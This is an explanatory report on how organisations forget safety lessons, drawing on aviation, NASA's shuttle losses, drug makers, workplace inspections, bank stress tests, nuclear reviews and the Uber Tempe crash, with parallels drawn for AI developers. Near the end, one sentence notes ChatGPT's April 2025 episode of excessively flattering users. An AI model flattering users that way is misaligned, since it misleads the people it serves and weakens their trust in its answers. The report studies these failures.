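The chart came from an earlier near-miss. In the 1980s, controllers at the same airport cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter for takeoff at about the same time. The 727's captain stopped on the grass about 130 feet from the river. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published the first one in 1986. Its basic layout hardly changed afterwards, while the tower's annual airline traffic grew from about 175,000 flights in 1991 to 294,000 in 2024. A rule that preserves the lesson of one near-miss can therefore become a hazard if nobody checks whether it still suits the traffic.

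In 2023, a change to the tower's procedures also removed the requirement to log when and why supervisors combined the helicopter controller's job with that of the controller handling planes. One person was doing both jobs on the night of the collision. The NTSB judged that without the log entry, supervisors were less likely to weigh the risk of combining the jobs.

Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were, though the 2013 proposal was made without it. Reagan National had many other problems that needed attention, and the NTSB also blamed the collision on the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to explain altimeter errors to its pilots. Without comparable counts from other airports, it is hard to say how unusual 85 very close encounters were.

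### What the FAA changed after the collision

The FAA restricted flights around the airport immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, about six weeks later, it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. Twelve years earlier, controllers had proposed moving that section.

By January 2026 the agency had removed all of Route 4, adjusted other helicopter routes and zones, and audited helicopter charts nationwide. It planned to finish updating the charts by 29 October 2026 and to publish stricter route design rules that December. The new Washington chart marks cautionary areas where helicopters and planes mix, much like the hotspots that the charting office had turned down.

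The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. One is to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such events. Another is to tell everyone involved in a near midair collision soon enough for them to investigate it. Such notice could help. One helicopter operator near Washington changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision alerts in passing planes.

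## Serious errors at drug makers and NASA

Unlike airlines, which mostly repeat the same kinds of flight, drug makers and NASA have to produce new things, as AI labs do, so extra caution after an accident takes people and money away from other work. Their records show what happens to that work as caution rises and fades.

### How drug makers responded to serious errors

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that organisations swing between safety and other aims, such as innovation or efficiency, a pattern they call organisational oscillation. They developed the theory from NASA's two space shuttle accidents and tested it on the firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

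Of the 146 firms, 48 had a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. These included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a new drug approved, and having to add a boxed warning to a drug's label. The researchers measured a firm's focus on innovation by its patent applications, and its focus on safety by its drug testing and its scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. After a serious error, firms applied for significantly fewer patents, did more testing and published more of these articles. The extra caution declined over time.

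Haunschild and colleagues claim that an error makes a firm focus more on safety and less on its other aims. When the effect fades, the firm becomes less cautious and returns to the riskier work it had put aside. Suppose a drug maker has 60 scientists developing drugs and 40 testing them, and moves 20 developers to testing after an error. The number of testers per developer rises from 0.67 to 1.5. Moving the 20 back cuts that ratio by more than half, although only a fifth of the scientists change jobs.

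The drug data fit this account, but they also fit others. A firm whose drug the regulator has rejected may have to run more trials for approval, so some of the extra testing could be compliance, like the flood insurance that disaster aid required. Testing may also decline later because the trials have finished. And firms run clinical trials to bring new drugs to market as well as to check their safety, so the measure of safety focus probably includes some innovation.

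Drug makers can be right to return to innovation, since patients need new drugs. Easterby-Smith and Lyles (2011) argue in *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* that some forgetting helps organisations drop outdated practices.

A simulation suggests that attention and knowledge need not fade together. In Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, a firm's safety knowledge, K, slowly follows its attention to safety, A:

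dK/dt = (A − K)/g when A is above K

dK/dt = (A − K)/d when A is below K

Here g is the time it takes to build knowledge and d the time it takes to lose it. After an error, attention jumps and then declines, but knowledge keeps growing until the two meet. A firm therefore knows most about safety after its attention has been falling for some time. If attention then dropped to zero and d were three years, knowledge would have a half-life of about 2.1 years (0.693 × 3).

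The model contains no new data. When Liu and Triantis made the chance of an error depend on the firm's knowledge, the swings shrank and knowledge settled slightly above its starting level. The cycle continued only with repeated outside shocks.

Focusing on one danger can also mean neglecting another. *Driven to Distraction* used accident reports from US natural gas pipeline operators between 2002 and 2012. After failures caused by human error, operators had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. The decline could be due to chance, as with the airlines, but chance doesn't easily explain the rise in other failures.

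### What rocket launchers remember

Researchers can use rocket launches to estimate how quickly organisations lose knowledge, because each launch either succeeds or fails. Madsen and Desai (2010) found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and lost the knowledge from failures more slowly. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches, 426 of them failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

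Nobody can measure an organisation's knowledge directly, so researchers infer it from later performance. They first turn past failures into a stock of experience that shrinks each year:

F(t) = δ·F(t − 1) + f(t)

f(t) is the number of failures in year t, and δ is the share of the old stock that survives from one year to the next. They build a similar stock, S, from successes, with its own δ. A logistic regression, which is a method for predicting outcomes with two possible values, then relates both stocks to p, the chance that the next launch fails. In simplified form:

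ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·F + c·S

If b is negative, failures become less likely as experience of failure grows. Researchers look for the value of δ that best predicts the launch results. For example, two organisations might each have had one failure, one last year and the other ten years ago. If both now launch equally reliably, δ is probably close to 1. If the second is no more reliable than an organisation that never had a failure, δ must be much lower.

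Madsen and Desai estimated that after one year organisations kept 89% of what they learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they learned from a success. If the losses continued at the same rate, the half-life would be 5.9 years for lessons from failures and about eight months for lessons from successes. Failures from one, five and ten years ago would together count as much as 1.76 new ones, while three successes of the same ages would count as about a third of a new one.

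The 5.9 years is longer than most of the half-lives estimated from flood insurance, but it may not measure memory alone. After a failure, engineers often change the rocket, and a better valve keeps working even if everyone forgets why they fitted it. Knowledge can also become useless when an organisation retires a rocket, which would look like forgetting in the data. Successes would seem to lose their value quickly even if nobody forgot anything, because an old success is much weaker evidence than a recent one that the current rocket works.

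Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, also treat know-how as a stock that grows with launches and depreciates, but they fix the depreciation rate in advance rather than estimate it.

New firms don't automatically learn from their industry's experience. The first three launches of SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket failed, and The Space Review's *All things old are new again* notes that some of the causes resembled those behind failures of rockets first flown decades earlier.

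Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learned little from small failures and near-misses. The magazine strategy+business gives the example of two shuttle flights, a few months apart, that lost foam insulation during launch. Atlantis returned safely in 2002, and NASA investigated only briefly. After the loss of Columbia, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents.

### From Challenger to Columbia

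The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that the joint had repeatedly behaved in ways its design did not allow, and that managers had come to treat this as an acceptable risk.

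The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces what became of the changes that followed.

| After Challenger | By the loss of Columbia in 2003 |
|---|---|
| NASA redesigned the booster joint, which took 32 months with testing | The redesigned boosters were still in use |
| NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters | Control went back to Johnson in 1996 and returned to headquarters in 2002 |
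| NASA set up a safety office at headquarters | The office had never had the direct authority that the Rogers Commission recommended |
| NASA stopped describing the shuttle as "operational", like an airliner | A 1995 advisory report called it "a mature and reliable system", and NASA reduced its own oversight |
| The commission told NASA to fly only as often as its resources allowed | Managers were working towards a fixed launch date in February 2004 for part of the space station |

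NASA kept the new booster joint, but its changes to who made decisions and how were easier to reverse. The agency began cutting shuttle costs in early 1991, five years after Challenger and less than three years after flights resumed. Some people thought it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that its many layers of safety inspection cost too much. When control of the shuttle programme returned to Johnson Space Center, Bryan O'Connor, who headed the programme at headquarters, called the move "a safety issue" and resigned.

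The number of NASA civil servants working on the shuttle fell by about half, from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,777 in 1999. Not all of them were safety staff, and a 1994 review attributed the early cuts mainly to greater efficiency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the programme was running with too little margin by 2003, but gave no simple answer on whether the budget had made it unsafe.

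Two close calls on a single flight in July 1999 brought some attention back to safety. An independent team warned NASA about "success-engendered safety optimism" and about technical areas in which only one person had the expertise needed. NASA later proposed spending $1.84 billion on shuttle upgrades over five years, but cut the plan by 34% a year later, mainly because operating costs had risen. Even so, the annual upgrade budget more than doubled, from $175 million in 1999 to $380 million in 2002, so NASA had not entirely forgotten the warnings.

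Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years after Columbia. The board based this judgement on NASA's history rather than a statistical estimate, but the cuts that began in 1991 suggest a similar timescale.

### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

A foam coating kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original design rules did not allow debris to come off the critical part of the tank, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a light press of a thumbnail could mark them. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300.

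NASA could class a problem during a flight as an "in-flight anomaly", which staff then had to fix or show to be safe before the next launch. In 1983 a piece of foam about 48 by 30 centimetres came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the tank joined the shuttle. Staff repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly without recording any fix for the foam.

By the end of 1990, NASA was treating foam damage as a maintenance problem between flights. In March 1992 it launched a shuttle before closing the foam anomaly from the previous mission. Later that year, after another large piece of foam came off the ramp, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people gradually stopped distinguishing between the two judgements, although only the first implies that foam could be dangerous.

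In October 2002, foam from the same ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA had classed the earlier ramp losses it knew about as anomalies, but managers rejected a recommendation to do the same for this one. They asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

At the review before the first of those flights, managers argued for launching on the grounds that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not lose foam again. The board later found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to tell, or about 10%.

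Three safe landings are weak evidence that the foam was safe. If each large piece of foam had a 20% chance of destroying the shuttle, the shuttle would still survive three in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

NASA had once responded very differently to a debris strike. In December 1988, about two months after flights resumed, debris from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis. Mission controllers had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found a tile missing. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath, and the commander later said heat might have burned through without it.

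NASA used a better material for later nose caps but did not improve its tracking of tile damage, even though the investigators had pointed out that better records would make trends easier to follow. When foam struck Columbia in January 2003, managers declined to have the crew inspect the damage or request pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

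The Columbia Accident Investigation Board takes this contrast as evidence that the programme lacked institutional memory. Columbia, unlike the shuttle in the earlier case, did not carry a robotic arm on that flight, but this doesn't explain why managers also turned down pictures from elsewhere.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book on the decision to launch Challenger. Vaughan argued that NASA's staff had mostly followed their own procedures. Each time they found damage to an O-ring, they analysed it and judged it tolerable. When the next flight succeeded, that level of damage became the standard for judging the next case. The standard could loosen in this way without anyone knowingly breaking a rule or forgetting that the damage had occurred.

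The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applies the idea to both accidents. The idea fits the foam losses well, because NASA's staff came to call them "in-family", meaning that they had seen the problem before and believed they understood it.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, argued that this explanation puts too much weight on culture and too little on power. In his view, managers launched Challenger because they could overrule the engineers who objected. The Rogers Commission's findings give this some support, since NASA had asked its contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe rather than that it was safe.

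The history of the foam supports both explanations. Staff took about two decades to get used to the losses, which fits Vaughan's account. But NASA was still trying to fix the problem. After heavy tile damage in 1997, it began nine flight tests of possible fixes, and it accepted the risk only when these had failed. NASA also had reasons to avoid delay when it made its decision in October 2002. If the next flight had slipped beyond early December, the space station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed its 2004 launch date.

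Hindsight is a problem here, as it was with the warnings near Reagan National. To measure how well normalisation predicts accidents, researchers would also have to count the accepted rule violations that never hurt anyone.

### Which causes of forgetting have the best evidence

Polidoro writes in *Never Again… Until Next Time* that firms most often forget because they grow complacent after a long period without serious errors. Polidoro also lists staff turnover, reorganisation and new leaders as causes. The drug and launch results show that the effect of an error weakens with time, but they don't show how much each of these causes contributes.

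The best-supported cause is a long quiet period. NASA's managers used past success to justify reducing oversight and flying with a known foam problem. In the near-miss experiments, people were more willing to take risks after a lucky escape. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* adds that success in preventing a repeat can create a false sense of security. But staff also leave and budgets change during a quiet period, so time since the last accident doesn't measure the effect of complacency alone.

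Most of the detailed evidence for schedule and cost pressure comes from NASA, where investigators found such pressure before both accidents. The fall in patents among drug makers suggests that safety competes with other work. Without a similar set of flights under less pressure, nobody can say how much difference the pressure made.

The evidence on reorganisation is weaker. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that returning control to Johnson revived old rivalries and communication problems, but it found no evidence that putting many shuttle contracts under one company had by itself increased technical risk. O'Connor defended the previous arrangement partly because it had worked for ten years without a mishap, which is also an argument from past success.

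Turnover has the least consistent support. It explained only part of the decline in flood insurance, and Easterby-Smith and Lyles report that attempts to link it to organisations' productivity have had ambiguous results. At NASA, the people who finished the foam ramps on the tanks all had more than 20 years' experience, so they had entered the trade before Challenger.

Staff departures probably matter most when written records are useless without the people who made them. The glassmaker Pilkington stored old technical records in boxes with barcodes that identified who had deposited each box, but not what was in it. To find anything, staff had to know what that person had worked on, and the person might have left years before.

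## Required inspections and reviews in workplaces, banks and nuclear plants

Caution at NASA and the drug makers declined during years without serious accidents. A required review could restore it without another accident, but this is hard to show because inspectors often visit places that have already had trouble.

Levine (2012), an economist, told a congressional subcommittee that two simple comparisons mismeasure the effect of workplace inspections. Workplaces, like airlines, tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, so comparing safety before and after an inspection overstates its benefit. Comparing inspected workplaces with all others understates the benefit, because dangerous workplaces are inspected more often.

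### Inspections assigned by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industry and region. The study counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of firms' safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

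Levine and colleagues found that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison firms. They also found evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period studied, and no sign that inspections harmed jobs, wages or sales.

The regulator chose which firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they picked similar uninspected firms themselves for comparison. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as "moderate", though it notes that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

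In a larger federal programme, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in 29 states, each year listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not inspect all of them, software chose at random which ones it would inspect. The inspectors arrived unannounced.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports results for 13,251 workplaces listed between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen by lottery for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so the effect of an inspection was a reduction of about 4%. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

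*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published study of the same programme, estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. Part of the difference from the 3% estimate comes from how each treats workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later anyway. About 24% of the workplaces that lost were inspected within three years, so the 3% reduction came from a gap in inspections of only about 54 percentage points (78 minus 24). That implies a reduction of nearly 6% per inspection. The longer period and other differences in method presumably account for the rest.

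*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. Most of those studies did not assign inspections at random, so the single-digit estimates from studies that assigned them by lottery are probably closer to the truth. An earlier review it cites found that the odds of an accident fell 5% after three or more years of enforcement.

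All these estimates leave out any effect that the threat of inspection has on its own, because people at the comparison workplaces also knew they could be inspected and may have been more careful as a result.

### What fades between visits

An inspection can reduce injuries without changing what anyone remembers. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, distinguish between employers who only correct the faults that inspectors cite and employers who start paying more attention to safety generally. A guard bolted onto a saw keeps working even if people forget why it was installed, but employers have to keep up the extra attention.

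Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010), in *The role of inspection sequence in compliance*, used 549,398 OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants from 1972 to 2006 to measure how the effect of inspections fades. The number of violations fell by 28 to 48% between a plant's first and second inspections, and much more slowly after that. It rose again as the time since the last inspection grew, by about 15% over five years.

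By these figures, if a plant's first inspection finds 100 violations, its second finds between 52 and 72. Another five years without a visit would raise those numbers to about 60 and 83, so the plant would lose between 16 and 39% of its improvement. If the loss is exponential, the improvement has a half-life of roughly 7 to 20 years, far longer than most estimates from flood insurance.

The half-life of an inspection's effect may be shorter than estimated. OSHA was more likely to return to plants where it had found many violations, and some of those plants would have improved by chance. If inspections caused less of the improvement, the later rise in violations would cancel a larger share of their effect. Ko and colleagues still considered the fading slow enough for OSHA to lengthen the two-year minimum between planned inspections and visit more new plants instead.

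Individual rules show even less fading. In *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2021) checked whether, over ten years, inspectors cited the same plant again under the same standard, using 91 frequently cited safety and health standards. For the median standard, 7.6% of planned inspections by the right kind of specialist led to a repeat citation. The rate rose in the first few years, mostly for health standards, and then stayed fairly stable.

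But inspectors miss many violations. In an older study that Mendeloff and colleagues cite, a panel of inspectors estimated that a visit the day before an accident would have caught most kinds of violation only 20 to 50% of the time. They put the figure at over 80% for missing machine guards.

Daily routines may deteriorate faster than equipment. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection records to study how well drug plants followed their quality procedures. Adherence tended to decline over time, and inspections halted the decline. Mergers appeared to worsen the decline, while being acquired seemed to help. Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the buyers were generally healthier firms, which may have had better quality control. He blames complacency for the general decline, but the inspection records don't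 show why adherence fell.

There is weaker evidence that scheduled inspections work better than inspections prompted by accidents. *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory* estimated how different inspection policies would affect laboratory workers' intention to follow safety rules. Inspecting only after accidents lowered the predicted chance of compliance from 26% to 18%, the largest drop from any single change. Retraining workers who broke the rules raised it to 51%. These figures describe intentions, and workers may behave differently in the lab.

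### How banks forget bad loans

Berger and Udell (2004), in *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behavior*, proposed that banks lend less carefully the longer it has been since their last wave of bad loans. In their account, loan officers who lived through it leave or lose their skills, and new ones have never seen a borrower fail. Internal reviewers have fewer bad loans by which to judge the officers, and shareholders and regulators see fewer signs that anything is wrong.

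The main test used more than 200,000 yearly observations of individual US banks from 1980 to 2000. In simplified form:

loan growth at bank b in year t = a(b) + k·(years since the bank's last bust) + other factors

The "bust" is whichever of the current and previous ten years had the largest reserves for bad loans relative to total lending. The term a(b) accounts for permanent differences between banks, and the other factors include the bank's health and the local economy. If banks loosen their standards as they forget, k should be positive.

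In the main results of their 2003 working paper, Berger and Udell estimated that annual growth in a bank's business and commercial property loans rose by 0.24 to 0.58 percentage points for each year since its bust. At 0.53 points, a bank's business lending would grow about 2.65 points faster five years after its bust than in the bust year, a large difference when average growth was 6.5%. The effect appeared in both decades and in banks of every size. It remained after they removed changes common to all banks in a given year, so the national business cycle alone did not explain it.

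Banks can lend faster without lowering their standards, however, and the more direct measures of standards gave weaker results. Banks with less than $1 billion in assets charged borrowers a smaller premium as the bust receded, with a drop of about 0.05 points a year in the smallest group. Larger banks hardly changed their premiums, and senior loan officers at about 60 large banks did not report easing their standards.

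Berger and Udell suggest that managers at large banks may have raised rates to compensate for looser judgement by staff below them. Alternatively, standards at those banks may have barely changed. The data did not include loan officers, so they can't show whether banks forgot because people left or because those who stayed lost their skills.

### Stress tests after 2008

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, introduced stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis. It estimates how much a large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and uses the result to set the bank's buffer of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The test is repeated every year, so the bank has to hold capital against a severe recession even if none of its staff remember one.

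Stress tests may have reduced the forgetting, but Berger and Udell's data end before the tests began. The tests also cover only the largest banks, while the lending effect appeared at banks of every size. A capital buffer protects a bank from losses on bad loans but doesn't make its loan officers better at spotting them. It might even lead them to take more risks because the bank is better protected.

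In 2018, ten years after the financial crisis, Congress narrowed the stress tests by raising the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest rules. The threshold went from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion, failed in March 2023 before it had ever taken the Federal Reserve's test. The test might not have caught its problem, because the bank lost heavily on bonds when interest rates rose, and rates fell in the main scenarios of those years.

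All 32 banks passed the Federal Reserve's stress test in June 2026, according to Daly (2026) in *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the projected fall in their combined capital was the smallest since the tests were reformed in 2020. A good result can mean that the banks are strong, that the scenario was mild or that banks have learned to do well on this test.

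In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bao (鲍) reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (roughly, "Fed passes stress test reform 6–1") that averaging will begin in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects averaging to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

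The arithmetic of averaging is simple. If x(t) is the result in year t, the requirement used to change by x(t) − x(t − 1) from one year to the next. With averaging, it changes by:

[x(t) + x(t − 1)]/2 − [x(t − 1) + x(t − 2)]/2 = [x(t) − x(t − 2)]/2

If a bank's results vary independently from year to year, averaging two years of them halves the typical change in its requirement, which matches the Federal Reserve's estimate. If a test revealed a new danger and the bank's result rose from 3% to 5%, its requirement would rise to only 4% at first, and would reach 5% a year later if the next result was also 5%. A bad result would also count for two years instead of one, so averaging slows the forgetting of an old danger as well as the response to a new one.

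Public comment is more likely to weaken the tests, since banks can argue against harsh scenarios and prepare for the ones they expect. The Federal Reserve (2026) says the changes increase transparency and public accountability. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against them, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and leave banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted by Bao, called the tests an increasingly hollow exercise and would rather use them to look for weaknesses than to set capital requirements.

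This looks like the loosening that Berger and Udell predict among outside overseers when problem loans are scarce. But banking groups had sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for more say in the stress tests, so lobbying and litigation may explain the change without any forgetting.

### Reviews in nuclear power

Many countries require a safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current standards and knowledge, including new evidence about earthquakes and floods, as well as with the rules in force when it was built. The United States relies instead on continuous oversight, with inspectors based at each plant.

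Nuclear operators began sharing information about near-misses more systematically after the lessons of one near-miss failed to reach another plant. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor saw the danger, but no clear warning reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the operators there made much the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

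US operators then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators worldwide founded a similar association. Both circulate reports of events and send teams of experienced staff from other plants to review each member every few years.

Shared reports have led to at least one important discovery. In 2001 inspectors found cracks in reactor parts at a plant in South Carolina, and the US regulator asked operators of similar reactors to check theirs. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant persuaded the regulator to let it run about six weeks past the proposed deadline. When workers inspected the reactor in early 2002, they found that acid had eaten through the steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The delay shows how easily a required inspection can be postponed to keep a plant running.

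The effect of these reviews on accidents has not been measured well. Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States fell sharply after the early 1980s, but nearly every operator joined the peer review system at once, leaving no comparison group, and regulation tightened over the same years. Voluntary near-miss reporting in aviation also lacks a comparison group. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a useful comparison between reviewed plants and others. The case for ten-yearly and peer reviews therefore rests mostly on plausibility and on examples like Davis-Besse.

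### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Japan was already reviewing tsunami risks at its nuclear plants before the Fukushima disaster. In 2006 the nuclear regulator told operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's official estimate was about 6 metres, and the ground around four of its reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

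TEPCO's managers doubted the assumptions behind the new figure and asked a civil engineering society to study the method. In 2009 a geologist on one of the regulator's panels brought up the tsunami of 869, whose limit is marked, according to local tradition, by a stone on Miyato. The regulator did not make TEPCO act. Japan's parliamentary inquiry later found that the company had postponed completion of the recheck from 2009 to 2016.

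TEPCO gave the regulator its estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and knocked out most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

The review had produced the evidence and people were still discussing it, so they had not forgotten it in the ordinary sense, but they had no firm deadline for acting on it. Acting might not have prevented the disaster. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government, partly because the real tsunami was much larger overall than estimated and came from a different direction, so a seawall designed for the estimate would probably have failed. One judge dissented, arguing that waterproofing the buildings could have helped.

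The operator of Tokai No. 2, a plant further south, raised the wall protecting its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres in response to a new tsunami estimate from the local prefecture. The tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water still got in through an unfinished section and disabled one pump, but two of the three emergency generators kept running.

### What reviews can compel, and how they weaken

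| Review | What it can compel | Who pays | How it can weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA inspection | Repairs and fines | Taxpayers for the inspectors, employers for repairs | Smaller budgets mean fewer visits |
| FDA inspection of drug plants | Corrections, or a delay in approving a drug | Taxpayers and drug companies' fees | Staff cuts mean fewer visits |
| Bank stress test | More capital | Large banks | Fewer banks covered, or easier scenarios |
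| Nuclear safety review | Upgrades or a shutdown, if the regulator insists | Plant operators | Missed deadlines and weak enforcement |
| Peer review among nuclear operators | Nothing by law, though other operators and insurers apply pressure | Member companies | Confidential reports that outsiders can't check |

Legal power matters only if the regulator uses it. Japan's nuclear regulator could have insisted on an answer about the tsunami risk, and the FAA could have enforced its own yearly review of helicopter charts around Washington. Peer reviewers have less formal power, but operators may speak more frankly to them than to a regulator who can impose fines.

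How a review is funded affects how it fails. If taxpayers fund the inspectors, a government can weaken the rule by cutting their budget, without changing its text. Mendeloff and colleagues note that President Reagan cut OSHA's enforcement budget on taking office. In 2025 JD Supra's *FDA Drug Inspections Post–Workforce Reductions* forecast a decline in routine FDA inspections after staff cuts. Inspections are cheap, costing OSHA roughly $3,400 each in the lottery study, but their benefit is spread over years and goes unnoticed by the workers who were spared injury.

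A company that must pay for any problems a review finds has a reason to dispute the findings or ask for another study, as TEPCO did. Required audits of AI developers could create the same incentive.

Regulators with few inspectors can still choose their visits better. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most. Berger and Udell proposed that supervisors get tougher the longer a bank has gone since its last bust, and that they send their most experienced examiners to banks that have had no trouble for years. Junior examiners would go to the banks in trouble, where they could see what a bad loan looks like.

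## Driverless-car crashes and GPT-4o's flattery

Most AI incidents are too recent to show whether their lessons will last. Driverless cars have a longer record, going back to 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Since then, companies have changed how they test such cars, and the US government has introduced a crash-reporting rule and later loosened it. ChatGPT's failure in April 2025, when it flattered users excessively, provides a shorter record.

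### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) towards a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted that she would cross its path.

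The software detected the imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in that situation and to rely on the operator in the driver's seat. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone.

Uber had already removed two safeguards. It turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and in autumn 2017 it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. It also had warnings, since operators routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and managers who seldom checked the videos still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and fired the other nine.

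The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired also contributed to the crash.

### Quick changes at Uber, slow ones in government

Uber stopped all road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. When tests resumed after nine months, Uber limited them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. It also left Volvo's braking system on and let its own software brake even when that could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

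Federal rules hardly changed. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary, and then evaluate them. In its reply, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had no agreed way to evaluate such information and that a requirement would not be "appropriate at this time".

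Both recommendations were still on NHTSA's list of open recommendations in June 2026, six and a half years after the NTSB made them. But a recommendation can stay open even after NHTSA has acted on it. The same list includes a 2017 recommendation to make manufacturers report incidents, and NHTSA has since done much of that.

### What required reporting made visible

In June 2021, more than three years after the Tempe crash, NHTSA ordered car makers and developers to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

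Public interest in the Tempe crash had probably faded long before the rule came. It is hard to say how much the crash contributed to the rule, since the NTSB had asked for incident reports six months before the crash.

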